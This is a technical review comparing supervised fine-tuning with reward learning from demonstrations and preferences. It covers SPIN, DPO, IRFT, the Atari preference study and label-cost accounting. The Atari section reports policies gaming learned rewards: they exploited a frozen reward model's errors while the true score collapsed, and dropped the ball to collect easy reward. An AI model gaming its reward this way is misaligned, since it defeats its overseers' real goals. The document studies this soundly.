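A reward that passes all of these checks may still not be worth building, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is simpler and trains on the editor's summaries directly. Conversion starts from the same summaries and adds only text the model wrote and labels determined by who wrote each text. The editor contributes nothing further, so it isn't obvious why conversion should produce a better policy.

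Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, study a general version of this puzzle. They start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A result computed only from a dataset can't contain more information about the world than the dataset does. A reward model fitted to human data may therefore lose information about what people want, but it can't add any, and neither can sampling new summaries and scoring them with that model. Yet policies trained with a reward model and fresh samples usually do better in practice than policies trained directly on the data.

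### When a reward model changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the detour through a reward model makes no difference. Suppose the developer can fit any reward of the form $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is a policy the developer could also train, and no others. Fitting the reward to comparisons then means minimising

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

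Training the policy directly on the comparisons minimises the same expression, over the same set of policies, as fitting a reward model first. Both therefore give the same solution, $\hat\pi$, and the fitted reward is $\log \hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning then maximises this reward plus a bonus for randomness. The best policy is proportional to $e^{\log \hat\pi}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again. With a KL penalty instead of the bonus, a similar argument shows that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the network can represent the best one. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation.

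A separate theorem covers demonstrations, and it needs no assumption about which rewards the network can represent. It concerns SPIN, which trains a model to prefer each demonstration to the model's own response. SPIN normally uses the logistic loss from DPO. Suppose it instead used a linear loss, which simply rewards a larger gap between the two log-probabilities. Apart from a constant factor, the average update would be

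$$\nabla \log \pi(y_E \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the SFT update. The second is always zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose only two summaries are possible, the policy gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the editor wrote the first. The policy computes these probabilities from two numbers called logits, one for each summary. The SFT update on the logits is (0.7, −0.7), which raises the first and lowers the second. Linear SPIN also subtracts the corresponding update for a summary sampled from the policy:

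| Sampled summary | Probability | Update for the sample | Demonstration's update minus the sample's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | (0.7, −0.7) | (0, 0) |
| Second | 0.7 | (−0.3, 0.3) | (1, −1) |
| Average | | (0, 0) | (0.7, −0.7) |

On average, linear SPIN makes exactly the same update as SFT. A single SPIN step is noisier because it is either zero or (1, −1). SPIN also requires the developer to generate a sample for every prompt.

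### Why the results can still differ

With the logistic loss, a pair has less influence on training as the policy learns to score the demonstration above the model's response. All pairs count equally at the start of a SPIN round, so the first update has, on average, the same direction as an SFT update. Later updates come mostly from prompts where the model's response still scores close to the demonstration or above it, a comparison SFT does not make.

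Real training also stops well short of the perfect solutions in the theorems, and two methods with the same ideal solution can stop in different places. Limiting the reward has a similar effect. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses that a model considers equally likely. The dataset contains only the third, so perfect SFT would give it a probability of 1. If the reward can only range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, inverse reinforcement learning gives it at most $e^2/(e^2+2) = 0.79$ and leaves about 0.11 for each of the others. That is useful if the other two were also good answers. But stopping SFT early would also leave them some probability, so the example supports limiting how closely a model fits the demonstrations more than it supports learning a reward.

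Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, that a good judge can be simpler to learn than a good producer. They illustrate it with a maze. A reward model only has to learn that good routes reach the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point in the maze. The same applies to writing a summary. A judge reads the finished text, but a writer who has got as far as "The council" must choose the next word while planning the rest of the sentence.

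DPO has the same difficulty, because learning its implicit reward, a sum of token log-probabilities, means learning the right choice at every token. Computing a reward from a policy takes only a logarithm, but getting a policy from a reward can take a full run of reinforcement learning. The policy and the reward contain the same information, but the policy may be much harder to learn from limited data.

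On this view, fitting a reward model first narrows the search. If training tends to find simple rewards, reinforcement learning has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the two-stage procedure picks the policy in this smaller set that best fits the comparisons. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the procedure adds an assumption that people's standards are fairly simple, which comes from how neural networks learn and not from the data.

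### Testing the explanation on summaries

The experiments used the Reddit summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, Swamy and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons and fitted a reward model to the same comparisons. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO on the best and worst. Everything except the training pairs stayed the same, including the optimiser and its settings.

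GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, with three training runs for each method. The online version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant when training used smaller fractions of the comparisons. Online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human data.

They considered five other explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence examined | Finding |
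|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples are useful in themselves | A theoretical argument | The labels on them come from the old comparisons |
| Direct training strays too far from the reference model | The same penalty in both methods | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts for online training | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | New pairs, all from one fine-tuned model | Online training still improved the DPO policy |
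| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | Reward models and policies as judges | Reward models were better, but on familiar text too |

The evidence doesn't fully rule out any of these. For example, when the pairs came from a single model, online training that started from the fine-tuned model only matched ordinary DPO. The last finding also fits the favoured explanation, since a judge that is easier to learn should be more accurate on familiar text too.

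If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is no simpler than producing one. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, leaving hardly any sequence to plan, and online training raised the win rate by only about 1%. In another, the researchers replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular reference summary. To judge by that measure, a model would need the reference summary, which it could then simply write out. Online training gave no improvement in that test.

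Both results support the explanation, but each could have another cause. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model that can't predict the reference summary is a poor one, and optimising against it should not help much under any theory. A third finding is better evidence: a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the policy's own size, as we would expect if judging summaries is easier than writing them.

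All the main experiments used human comparisons, but Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations. With converted pairs, however, a bias toward simple rewards could lead the reward model to learn an editor's stylistic habits instead of quality, because those habits may be simpler to learn.

### Training both ways on the same demonstrations

Li and colleagues compared SFT and reward learning directly on demonstrations. Their inverse-reinforcement-learning derivation gives the same difference between two gradients as linear SPIN, so using that formula exactly to train the policy's own weights would only reproduce SFT on average. In their experiments, they put the difference through the logistic function, as SPIN does. Their method, IRFT, generalizes SPIN and can sample new responses several times during a pass through the data.

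They trained on 50,000 dialogues from UltraChat and tested on six standard benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and resistance to popular misconceptions. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model on demonstrations and model responses, used it to improve the policy, and repeated both steps. Two researchers worked on both projects, so the results are not fully independent.

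| Study and model | Measure | SFT model | After reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Pythia 1.4B | Average of six benchmarks | 37.27 | 37.69 |
| Li and colleagues, Zephyr 7B with LoRA | Average of six benchmarks | 59.86 | 60.87 |
| Zeng and colleagues, Pythia 1B | Wins against a 6.9B model | 24% | 33% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Average of six benchmarks | 60.03 | 62.76 |
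| Zeng and colleagues, Mistral 7B | MT-Bench, a conversation test | 5.37 | 6.60 |

Reward learning scores higher than SFT in every row, but the first row is weak evidence. The score of 37.69 is the best of four settings and used four passes through the data, while SFT used two. With two passes, reward learning scored 37.36 and 37.43. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, every version scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was too weak for the comparison to be very informative.

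The Zephyr comparison is better. In their experiment with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, Li and colleagues included an SFT run on the same data, and reward learning beat it by one point. When they trained all the weights, reward learning raised the average from 59.48 to as much as 61.03, but they left out further SFT because the starting model had already been through it and they expected more to do harm. Their LoRA results suggest otherwise, since further SFT raised the score from 59.48 to 59.86.

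Much of the improvement comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It accounts for 62% of the lead over SFT in the LoRA comparison and 63% of the gain that Zeng and colleagues report for Mistral. Averaging over six tests makes the improvement look broader than it was. In both cases, the model trained with reward learning scored slightly lower on MMLU than the SFT model.

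Li and colleagues also found a problem with the SFT checkpoint used as the starting model in the original SPIN experiments. SPIN's largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 26.76 to 35.10. A later version of the same checkpoint scored 34.19 without self-play, against 26.23 for the earlier version on the same evaluation software. Changing the checkpoint therefore raised the GSM8K score almost as much as SPIN did, although the later version's average across the six benchmarks was slightly lower.

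Li and colleagues used each model's implicit reward to choose between the responses in UltraFeedback's preference pairs. The SFT model's reward agreed with the recorded preference 42.6% of the time and SPIN's 42.8%, both worse than guessing. IRFT's agreed 55.6% of the time, which is better but still weak. Their version with a separate reward model also scored above SFT on 10,000 demonstrations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. However, the public reward model that graded the results had also selected the demonstrations, so the test favours whichever method best fits that model's scoring.

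In the summarisation experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the demonstrations were 10,000 summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had been through RLHF. GPT-4o compared the 1-billion-parameter student with that model. A rise from 24% to 33% is substantial for a student that size, and the reward model also improved over the rounds at predicting real human preferences. But the demonstrations already reflected a reward fitted to human comparisons, and a reward model may recover that standard more easily than an editor's.

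Their Mistral results compare the final policy with the fine-tuned model it started from, not with that model after more SFT, so some of the gain could come from extra training. SPIN also received extra training, which makes it a useful comparison. Its MT-Bench score rose to 6.16 after one round, close to the new method's 6.33 at the same stage, then fell to 3.29 after another. Li and colleagues saw no such collapse in their second SPIN round on Zephyr, so the drop may be due to the settings.

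On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the new reward model's overall score rose from 55.9% to 69.8%. But its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the level of guessing.

### Where fine-tuning did as well

RARO and PARED also beat SFT in some of their experiments, and RARO's lead was large. But several other studies found little benefit from adding preferences to good demonstrations.

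In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues examined why training on an AI model's preferences had seemed so effective. The usual recipe was to fine-tune a model on GPT-3.5's answers, then train it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. In their tests, the preference stage often raised the win rate by more than ten points. But when they fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts, supervised fine-tuning alone matched or beat the two-stage recipe across several model families. The result was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

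They also used GPT-4 both to write answers and to judge them. They fine-tuned a model on GPT-4's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, they paired GPT-4's answer with one from the fine-tuned model, had GPT-4 label the better of the two, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The pairs are almost converted demonstrations, except that GPT-4 chose the better answer instead of the demonstration always being preferred. The resulting model did little or no better than one trained with SFT on all of GPT-4's answers, even though GPT-4 also judged the final test and should have favoured a model trained on its preferences.

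This is the most direct evidence against expecting a gain from conversion, but it covers only one form of conversion. The pairs came from the fine-tuned model at the start, and the researchers never refreshed them as the policy changed. Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their result to human feedback. People may not write the answers they would prefer to read, especially when they have to write thousands, whereas a strong model's answers are usually close to what it would choose.

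In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars spent about a year writing and approving answers that follow a framework based on Islamic ethics, theology and law. This produced about 2,800 demonstrations and 5,400 preference pairs. In 91% of the pairs, an expert's answer is ranked above a model response that an expert had marked as unacceptable. The pairs are therefore close to converted demonstrations, except that an expert verified the labels.

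The researchers added this data to a much larger training set for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Three senior scholars compared the models' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote each one. The model trained with the expert demonstrations won 51.3% of judgements against a baseline trained without them and lost 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made a much smaller difference. The model trained with both kinds of data won 28.0% of judgements against the model trained with only the demonstrations and lost 20.9%, a gap that could easily be chance ($p = 0.166$).

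That result is inconclusive. In this comparison, the scholars agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, and they called more than a third of the cases ties. The expert pairs also made up less than 3% of the preference data, so their effect may have been too small to detect. The larger gain from demonstrations is also harder to interpret, because the models trained on them wrote more than twice as many words as the baseline, and longer answers tended to win. Length can't explain the comparison between the two expert-trained models, whose answers were about equally long.

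In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on tasks that included deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. For this task, each preference pair consisted of the correct label as the preferred answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one. The pairs added no information, because with only two options the correct label already determines the incorrect one. SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. SFT followed by DPO got about 73 more of the 40,430 examples right than SFT alone, and each method was run only once.

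In this task, the near-tie follows from the formulas. If the model's logits for the right and wrong labels are $a$ and $b$, SFT minimises $-\log \sigma(a-b)$. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference model, so it becomes $-\log \sigma(\beta(a-b))$. The two losses are identical when $\beta = 1$, and Feng and Yang used $\beta = 0.2$.

Their other task was continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, with the original as the winner and GPT-2's attempt as the loser. Conversion raised a measure of overlap with the original by 0.19 points with 97 pairs, and by 0.28 with 65 pairs from poems that SFT had not used. The SFT model's own score had a standard deviation of about 0.28 across repeated samplings. Using five losers per poem increased the dataset to 325 pairs and removed the gain. GPT-2 is far smaller than any model a developer would use for this now. Overlap with Shakespeare is also a poor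 measure of a poem's quality, and it favors imitation.

### A fair comparison for a new project

These results suggest that developers should test conversion on their own task before relying on it. For a fair comparison with SFT, both methods need the same demonstrations in the same form. Giving SFT only final answers when worked solutions are available puts it at a disadvantage. Both methods should also have access to any other source of information, such as a strong model that rates responses or checks labels. Otherwise, the test measures the value of that extra information.

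SFT needs as much tuning as the method it is compared with. This means trying several learning rates and numbers of passes over the data, then choosing the version whose outputs people prefer. The InstructGPT results showed that the loss on unseen demonstrations is a poor guide to which version that will be.

Equal computation is harder to arrange. Training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model over it once. If running the model over one response takes one unit, SFT takes about three units per demonstration. DPO takes at least nine units per converted pair: one to write the model's response, six to train on both responses, and two to score them with the reference model. SFT can therefore make three passes for every pass of DPO. Methods that also train a reward model or a critic take more computation.

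Four runs would separate the possible causes of a gain:

| Run | Training | A gain over the run above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT with its usual budget | |
| 2 | SFT with the budget of run 4 | More training helps |
| 3 | DPO on a fixed set of converted pairs, with the same total budget | Contrast with the model's own responses helps |
| 4 | A learned reward with fresh responses | A separate reward or fresh responses help |

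The decisive comparison is between runs 2 and 4. The judge should have no part in training and should see the outputs in random order without knowing their source. Smaller differences take more judgements to detect. If people truly prefer one policy 60% of the time, a developer needs about 200 comparisons, not counting ties, for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. At 55%, the developer needs about 780. The developer also needs several training runs of each method, because a lucky run can easily produce a gap of a point or two. If the two methods still perform about equally well, SFT is the better choice, since it needs fewer resources and leaves no learned reward for the policy to exploit.

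## How much human effort each route needs

Supervised fine-tuning needs little computing, but people have to produce the demonstrations, and their time can cost more than the computing. Papers on learning from feedback often call a method efficient without saying whether it saves labels, human hours or training steps. A method that saves one of these can use more of another.

Suppose an editor takes five minutes to write a summary and one minute to compare two. If one method needs 20 written summaries to reach a target quality and another needs 60 comparisons, the second takes 60 minutes of the editor's time instead of 100, but it also needs three times as much training.

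| Method | Labels | Editor's time | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20 | 100 minutes | 1 million |
| Comparisons | 60 | 60 minutes | 3 million |

Demonstrations need fewer labels and training steps, but comparisons take less of the editor's time. The number of training steps matters most on a physical robot, where each step takes real time and someone may have to stand by, whereas steps in a simulator require only computation.

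More generally, if people produce $n_D$ demonstrations at $t_D$ minutes each and make $n_C$ comparisons at $t_C$ minutes each, the total human time is

$$H = n_D t_D + n_C t_C + S,$$

where $S$ covers everything else, such as writing instructions, training labellers, waiting for the model and checking the result. $S$ is easy to forget. In the Lunar Lander study, 15 minutes of demonstrations relied on about an hour of preparation. For a team that already has demonstrations, the first term is zero, which is the main attraction of converting them into comparisons. But the team should still check the converted reward, and 400 test comparisons at a minute each would take the editor almost seven hours.

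### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, measured both kinds of feedback in human hours. They trained policies on nine games without giving the policies access to the score. Six games came from earlier work, and the researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because random exploration makes little progress in them. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game.

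The researchers first trained the policy to imitate these recordings. The policy then played the game, and an annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of its play. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained the policy on it for 50 million steps, collecting new comparisons throughout. They kept the demonstrations in the training data and added a loss term that pushed the policy to assign a higher value to the expert's action than to the alternatives.

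The four labelling schedules used 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons. In the largest, 500 comparisons came at the start and the rest at a falling rate. Even 6,800 comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps of play, less than 1% of the steps the policy trained on.

Some runs also used automatic labels. For each initial query, the program paired each of the two clips shown to the annotator with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration clip as better. This produced two extra pairs per query without extra human work, so 500 initial queries gave 1,000 automatic labels. The program added no automatic labels later in training.

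The table gives scores on the 6,800-label schedule. In the last column, training also used the demonstrations and the automatic labels.

| Game | Recorded play | Tester's average score | Comparisons alone | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 43 minutes | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 12 minutes | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 47 minutes | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 37 minutes | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
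| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 minutes | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Pong | 20 minutes | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 12 minutes | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Q*bert | 84 minutes | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 64 minutes | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations made the biggest difference in the three games that are hard to explore, and in Q*bert. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye rarely award points, so most pairs of short clips contain none and the annotator can only call them a tie. Automatic labels are never ties, which may be why they raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but made no significant difference in most other games. In Private Eye, adding comparisons without automatic labels left the policy much worse than imitation alone.

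Weak demonstrations could lower scores. The tester who provided them was mediocre at Enduro, and policies trained on both demonstrations and comparisons scored lower there than policies trained on comparisons alone. When the researchers gradually switched off the imitation term, Enduro scores improved but Montezuma's Revenge scores got worse. In Breakout, good players send the ball through a tunnel behind the wall, but the tester never did, so the automatic labels trained the reward model to give higher reward to play without the tunnel.

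Adding comparisons clearly improves on imitation alone. The method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games according to the paper's abstract, and in all but Private Eye according to its results section. Even so, the policy in the last column scored below the tester in six games, and in Seaquest it never learned to come up for air.

### Counting the hours

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They calculate human time at 750 comparisons an hour and 15 steps of recorded play a second. To compare results across games, they rescaled each game's scores so that random play is 0 and the best result from any method is 1. With 3,400 comparisons plus demonstrations and automatic labels, the lowest score in any game was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons alone. The combined approach took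 4.7 to 5.9 hours of human time, depending on the game, compared with 9.1 hours for comparisons alone.

The choice of games helped produce this result. The researchers added three of the nine because policies struggle with them without demonstrations, so the pooled scores were likely to favour demonstrations. However, the hours include more recorded play than the method needed. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, raised scores significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them.

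Q*bert shows how the calculation works for one game.

| Activity | Demonstrations and the shortest schedule | Comparisons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Playing | 75,472 steps at 15 a second: 1.4 hours | none |
| Comparing | 1,133 at 750 an hour: 1.5 hours | 6,800 at 750 an hour: 9.1 hours |
| Total | 2.9 hours | 9.1 hours |

The policy trained on comparisons alone needed three times as much human time as the other policy and scored lower. Both played for 50 million steps, so the saving was only in human time.

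The saving may be smaller than it looks, because training on comparisons alone worked better with 3,400 comparisons than with 6,800. The smaller set took 4.5 hours of work and led to a score of 7,800, compared with 5,800 for the larger set. More labels should not make a policy worse, so the difference is probably noise from running each experiment only three times. The researchers say that the 2.9-hour policy beat the one trained on 6,800 comparisons, but not whether it beat the one trained on 3,400. If it did, the saving is 1.6 hours.

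An hour of expert play may also cost more than an hour of comparing clips. Using the figures in the table, the mixed approach is cheaper if the tester earns less than about 5.4 times a labeller's hourly wage. The limit falls to about 2.2 times if the comparison is with the 3,400-comparison run. Neither figure includes the time the tester spent getting good at Q*bert. If the recordings already exist, the only new human work is the hour and a half of comparisons.

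### When people gave the labels

In most of the experiments, including those on Q*bert, a program that could see the game's score chose between the clips, so nobody spent those hours comparing them. Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no background in reinforcement learning, but only for runs that already had demonstrations. They never tested comparisons alone with real people, so the claim that demonstrations halve human time is based entirely on simulated labels.

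The contractors' labels gave results similar to the program's in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which hurt Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect elsewhere. They also rewarded what looked like progress, a bigger problem that more hours of the same labelling would not have fixed. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score has no such penalty, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

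The study also suggests that people have to keep labelling while the policy trains. The researchers froze the reward model from the best run on the full schedule and used it to train a new policy. Although this reward model had all its labels from the beginning, the new policy never did significantly better than one trained alongside its reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it raised the predicted reward by exploiting the reward model's errors while the real score collapsed. A team that plans to reuse one set of comparisons for later policies may therefore need to collect more.

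Reusing old demonstrations can also take engineering time. At one point the researchers blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the policy's own play. This mismatch cut scores to zero in the games that depended on demonstrations.

### Choosing questions after a demonstration

The Atari study picked clips for comparison at random. Better questions might need fewer answers, and a demonstration can help a program choose them. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by hand. For a simulated car, these are its speed, its heading, and its distances from the centre of the lane and from other vehicles. The program gives every possible set of weights $\omega$ a probability, then updates it with each demonstration and each answer:

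$$b(\omega) \propto P(\omega) \prod P(\text{demonstration} \mid \omega) \prod P(\text{answer} \mid \omega).$$

To choose the next question, it looks for the pair of clips with the highest expected information gain,

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega)\big].$$

$H$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the weights describing what the person wants were known. If the two clips are identical, the answer is a coin flip, so the first term is one bit. Knowing the weights wouldn't make the answer any more predictable, so the second term is also one bit and the gain is zero. An earlier method, volume removal, scored questions only by how unpredictable the answer was, so it gave a pair of identical clips the highest possible score.

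In tests with simulated users, one demonstration followed by 10 questions worked as well as 30 questions alone for the car, 35 for Lunar Lander and 20 for a robot arm, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 questions. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one helped in the first two tasks but slowed learning with the arm, where good demonstrations are harder to produce.

Whether this saves time depends on how long each question takes. At 4.8 seconds each, 10 to 25 comparisons take 48 seconds to two minutes, and few people could learn to steer a robot arm and record a good demonstration that quickly. But in a later test with real people, the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question. If the person has to wait, the same questions take about 8 to 21 minutes, and recording a demonstration seems quicker. With that wait, one carefully chosen question takes as long as about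 ten random comparisons, so it has to be about ten times as useful to save human time.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order of the two kinds of feedback, using one demonstration and 15 questions. Across four simulated tasks, with 100 random rewards for each, the estimated weights were consistently but only slightly closer to the true ones when the demonstration came first. The users were simulated, and the demonstration was the highest-reward trajectory found in a set of 500,000 random questions, so it had none of the errors that people make at the controls. The factors in the formula multiply to the same result in any order, so the order cannot matter if the questions are fixed in advance. Starting with the demonstration helps only because the program can use it to choose its questions.

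In the user study, 15 people trained a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred the mixed system and thought it did the task better. Although many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, participants did not rate the mixed system as significantly easier to use, and several complained about the wait for questions. The researchers chose these numbers of demonstrations and comparisons because they gave similar results with a simulated user, not because they took equal time. No one trained the robot on comparisons alone.

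The study's rule for when to stop asking questions may be its most useful part for a team with a fixed budget. The program subtracts a penalty, such as the time a person needs to answer, from each question's expected information gain, and stops when even the best question has a negative balance. It is hard to decide how many minutes a bit of information is worth, though, and the rule also needs a probability for every possible reward, which is impractical for a large reward model.

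### Saving labels with cheaper data

Another way to save labels is to train the reward model before anyone gives feedback. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) starts with bad behaviour, which is easy to collect. A random policy takes 50,000 steps in a simulator, and a program labels every step with the lowest possible reward. The reward model trains on these labels, and the policy then trains briefly so that people don't spend their first comparisons on more random movement.

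Adding this step to four existing methods on nine simulated robot tasks significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse. The original methods had access to the same random data, so the gain came from how the new method used it. In these tests, a program with access to the true reward gave the feedback.

Sixteen people took part in a smaller experiment. Seven taught a simulated pendulum to swing up and balance with 40 comparisons, and 12 taught a cart to balance a pole with 48 (three people did both). In both tasks, the pre-trained version did significantly better on at least one measure than PEBBLE, the method it extended. Most participants had a background in AI, but none had designed the method.

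The sessions show that a label count can be a poor measure of human time. Each participant gave feedback to both versions, making at most 96 comparisons per task. At the Atari study's rate, that would take less than eight minutes, but a session lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. The rest of the time presumably went on instructions, practice, watching clips again and waiting for the policies to train. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved each person about four minutes, or more if it also shortened the waiting.

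For text, this kind of pre-training has the same weakness as adding noise to create the worse example in each pair, because a random policy would write only gibberish. Rejected drafts from a similar task might work better. In three of the robot tasks, clumsy behaviour from a related task helped about as much as random behaviour from the task itself.

The method in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2023) mainly saves training steps. It trains a reward model to give 0 to states the policy visits and a fixed value $k$ to states the expert visits. It also blends the two kinds of trajectory into intermediate examples, so a blend that is 70% expert gets a target of $0.7k$. The resulting reward rises gradually towards expert behaviour, which makes it easier for the policy to follow.

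The method learned from one expert trajectory per task, with no record of the expert's actions. After two million steps, it came close to the expert on five simulated walking and running tasks. On the hardest body, a humanoid, its two versions scored 94% and 97% of the expert's reward, while the best earlier method scored 78%. It also learned in fewer steps than most of the earlier methods. All the methods had the same single demonstration per task, so the experiment doesn't show whether this one saves human effort.

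In two harder tasks, opening a door and turning a pen in a robot hand, every method that learned only from expert observations failed, even when given more observations. Adding a ranking of ten trajectories solved both. If a person could rank ten trajectories in a few minutes, this would be an excellent use of human time. But the ranking was based on the true reward, and the trajectories came from another policy's training history. Such policies usually learn from the true reward. If this one did, a team without a reward would have no easy way to get the ten trajectories.

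### Fitting one reward to both sources

The Atari method used demonstrations mainly to train the policy and comparisons mainly to train the reward. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) fit one reward to all the feedback with a method called LEOPARD. It turns the feedback into partial orderings, which rank some items and leave others unranked. A demonstration ranks above everything the policy has done, a failed demonstration ranks below everything the policy has done, and an ordinary comparison ranks one clip above another. As in the Plackett-Luce model, each ranked item is compared with everything below it.

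Suppose the editor writes two summaries and prefers the first, and the model writes two more. The first summary is compared with the other three, and the second with the model's two. If the four rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the editor's summaries win these comparisons with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.58. The loss includes no preference between the model's two summaries until somebody compares them.

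The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each. Programs supplied all the feedback. The table shows the final reward from comparisons alone, from demonstrations alone, and from a mixture using half of each budget. The last column gives the best result from two earlier methods of combining the same feedback.

| Task | Full budget | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Half of each | Best earlier method |
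|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 512 comparisons or 8 demonstrations | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | 128 or 4 | −252 | 580 | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | 512 or 8 | −163 | −34 | −140 | −684 |
| Ant | 1,024 or 8 | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | 150 |

LEOPARD made much better use of the mixture than the earlier methods did, although the comparison was not entirely even. The researchers set the budgets based on how much feedback LEOPARD needed, and LEOPARD could use rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods ignored. They also excluded some disastrous runs from the Cliff Walking results, including two of LEOPARD's 16 runs with the mixture.

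The case for mixing demonstrations and comparisons is weaker. An even mix did slightly better than demonstrations alone in two tasks and worse in the other two, and most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The mix clearly beat a single source only once, against comparisons alone in Cliff Walking.

Depending on the task, the researchers counted one demonstration as equal to 32, 64 or 128 comparisons in the budget. At 4.8 seconds per comparison, these take about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.2 minutes. The three ways of spending the budget therefore take equal human time only if a demonstration takes that long to record. If an expert could record one in a minute, using demonstrations alone would take the least human time in every task. The recording time is hypothetical in these experiments, because the demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward.

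*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes AIHF, a method for language models. AIHF updates one reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's current responses and preferred responses above rejected ones. It then trains the policy on that reward and repeats both steps.

They explain the possible advantage with a simplified case where the policy chooses from a short list of responses. Suppose an editor can write two styles of summary and used the first in 60 of 100 demonstrations. In four comparisons, the editor preferred the first style three times. The standard sequence in effect adds a reward learned from the demonstrations to one learned from the comparisons. This multiplies the odds of 1.5 and 3 to give 4.5, so the policy writes in the first style 82% of the time. AIHF pools the data instead,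 so the policy writes in the first style (60 + 3) out of 104 times, or 61%, which is close to the 60% in the demonstrations alone.

That protects the policy from a small, noisy set of comparisons, but it can also discount good ones, because the editor may not always write in the style they prefer. If the editor writes in the second style out of habit, the four comparisons may be better evidence of what the editor wants than the 100 demonstrations, but AIHF would give them almost no weight.

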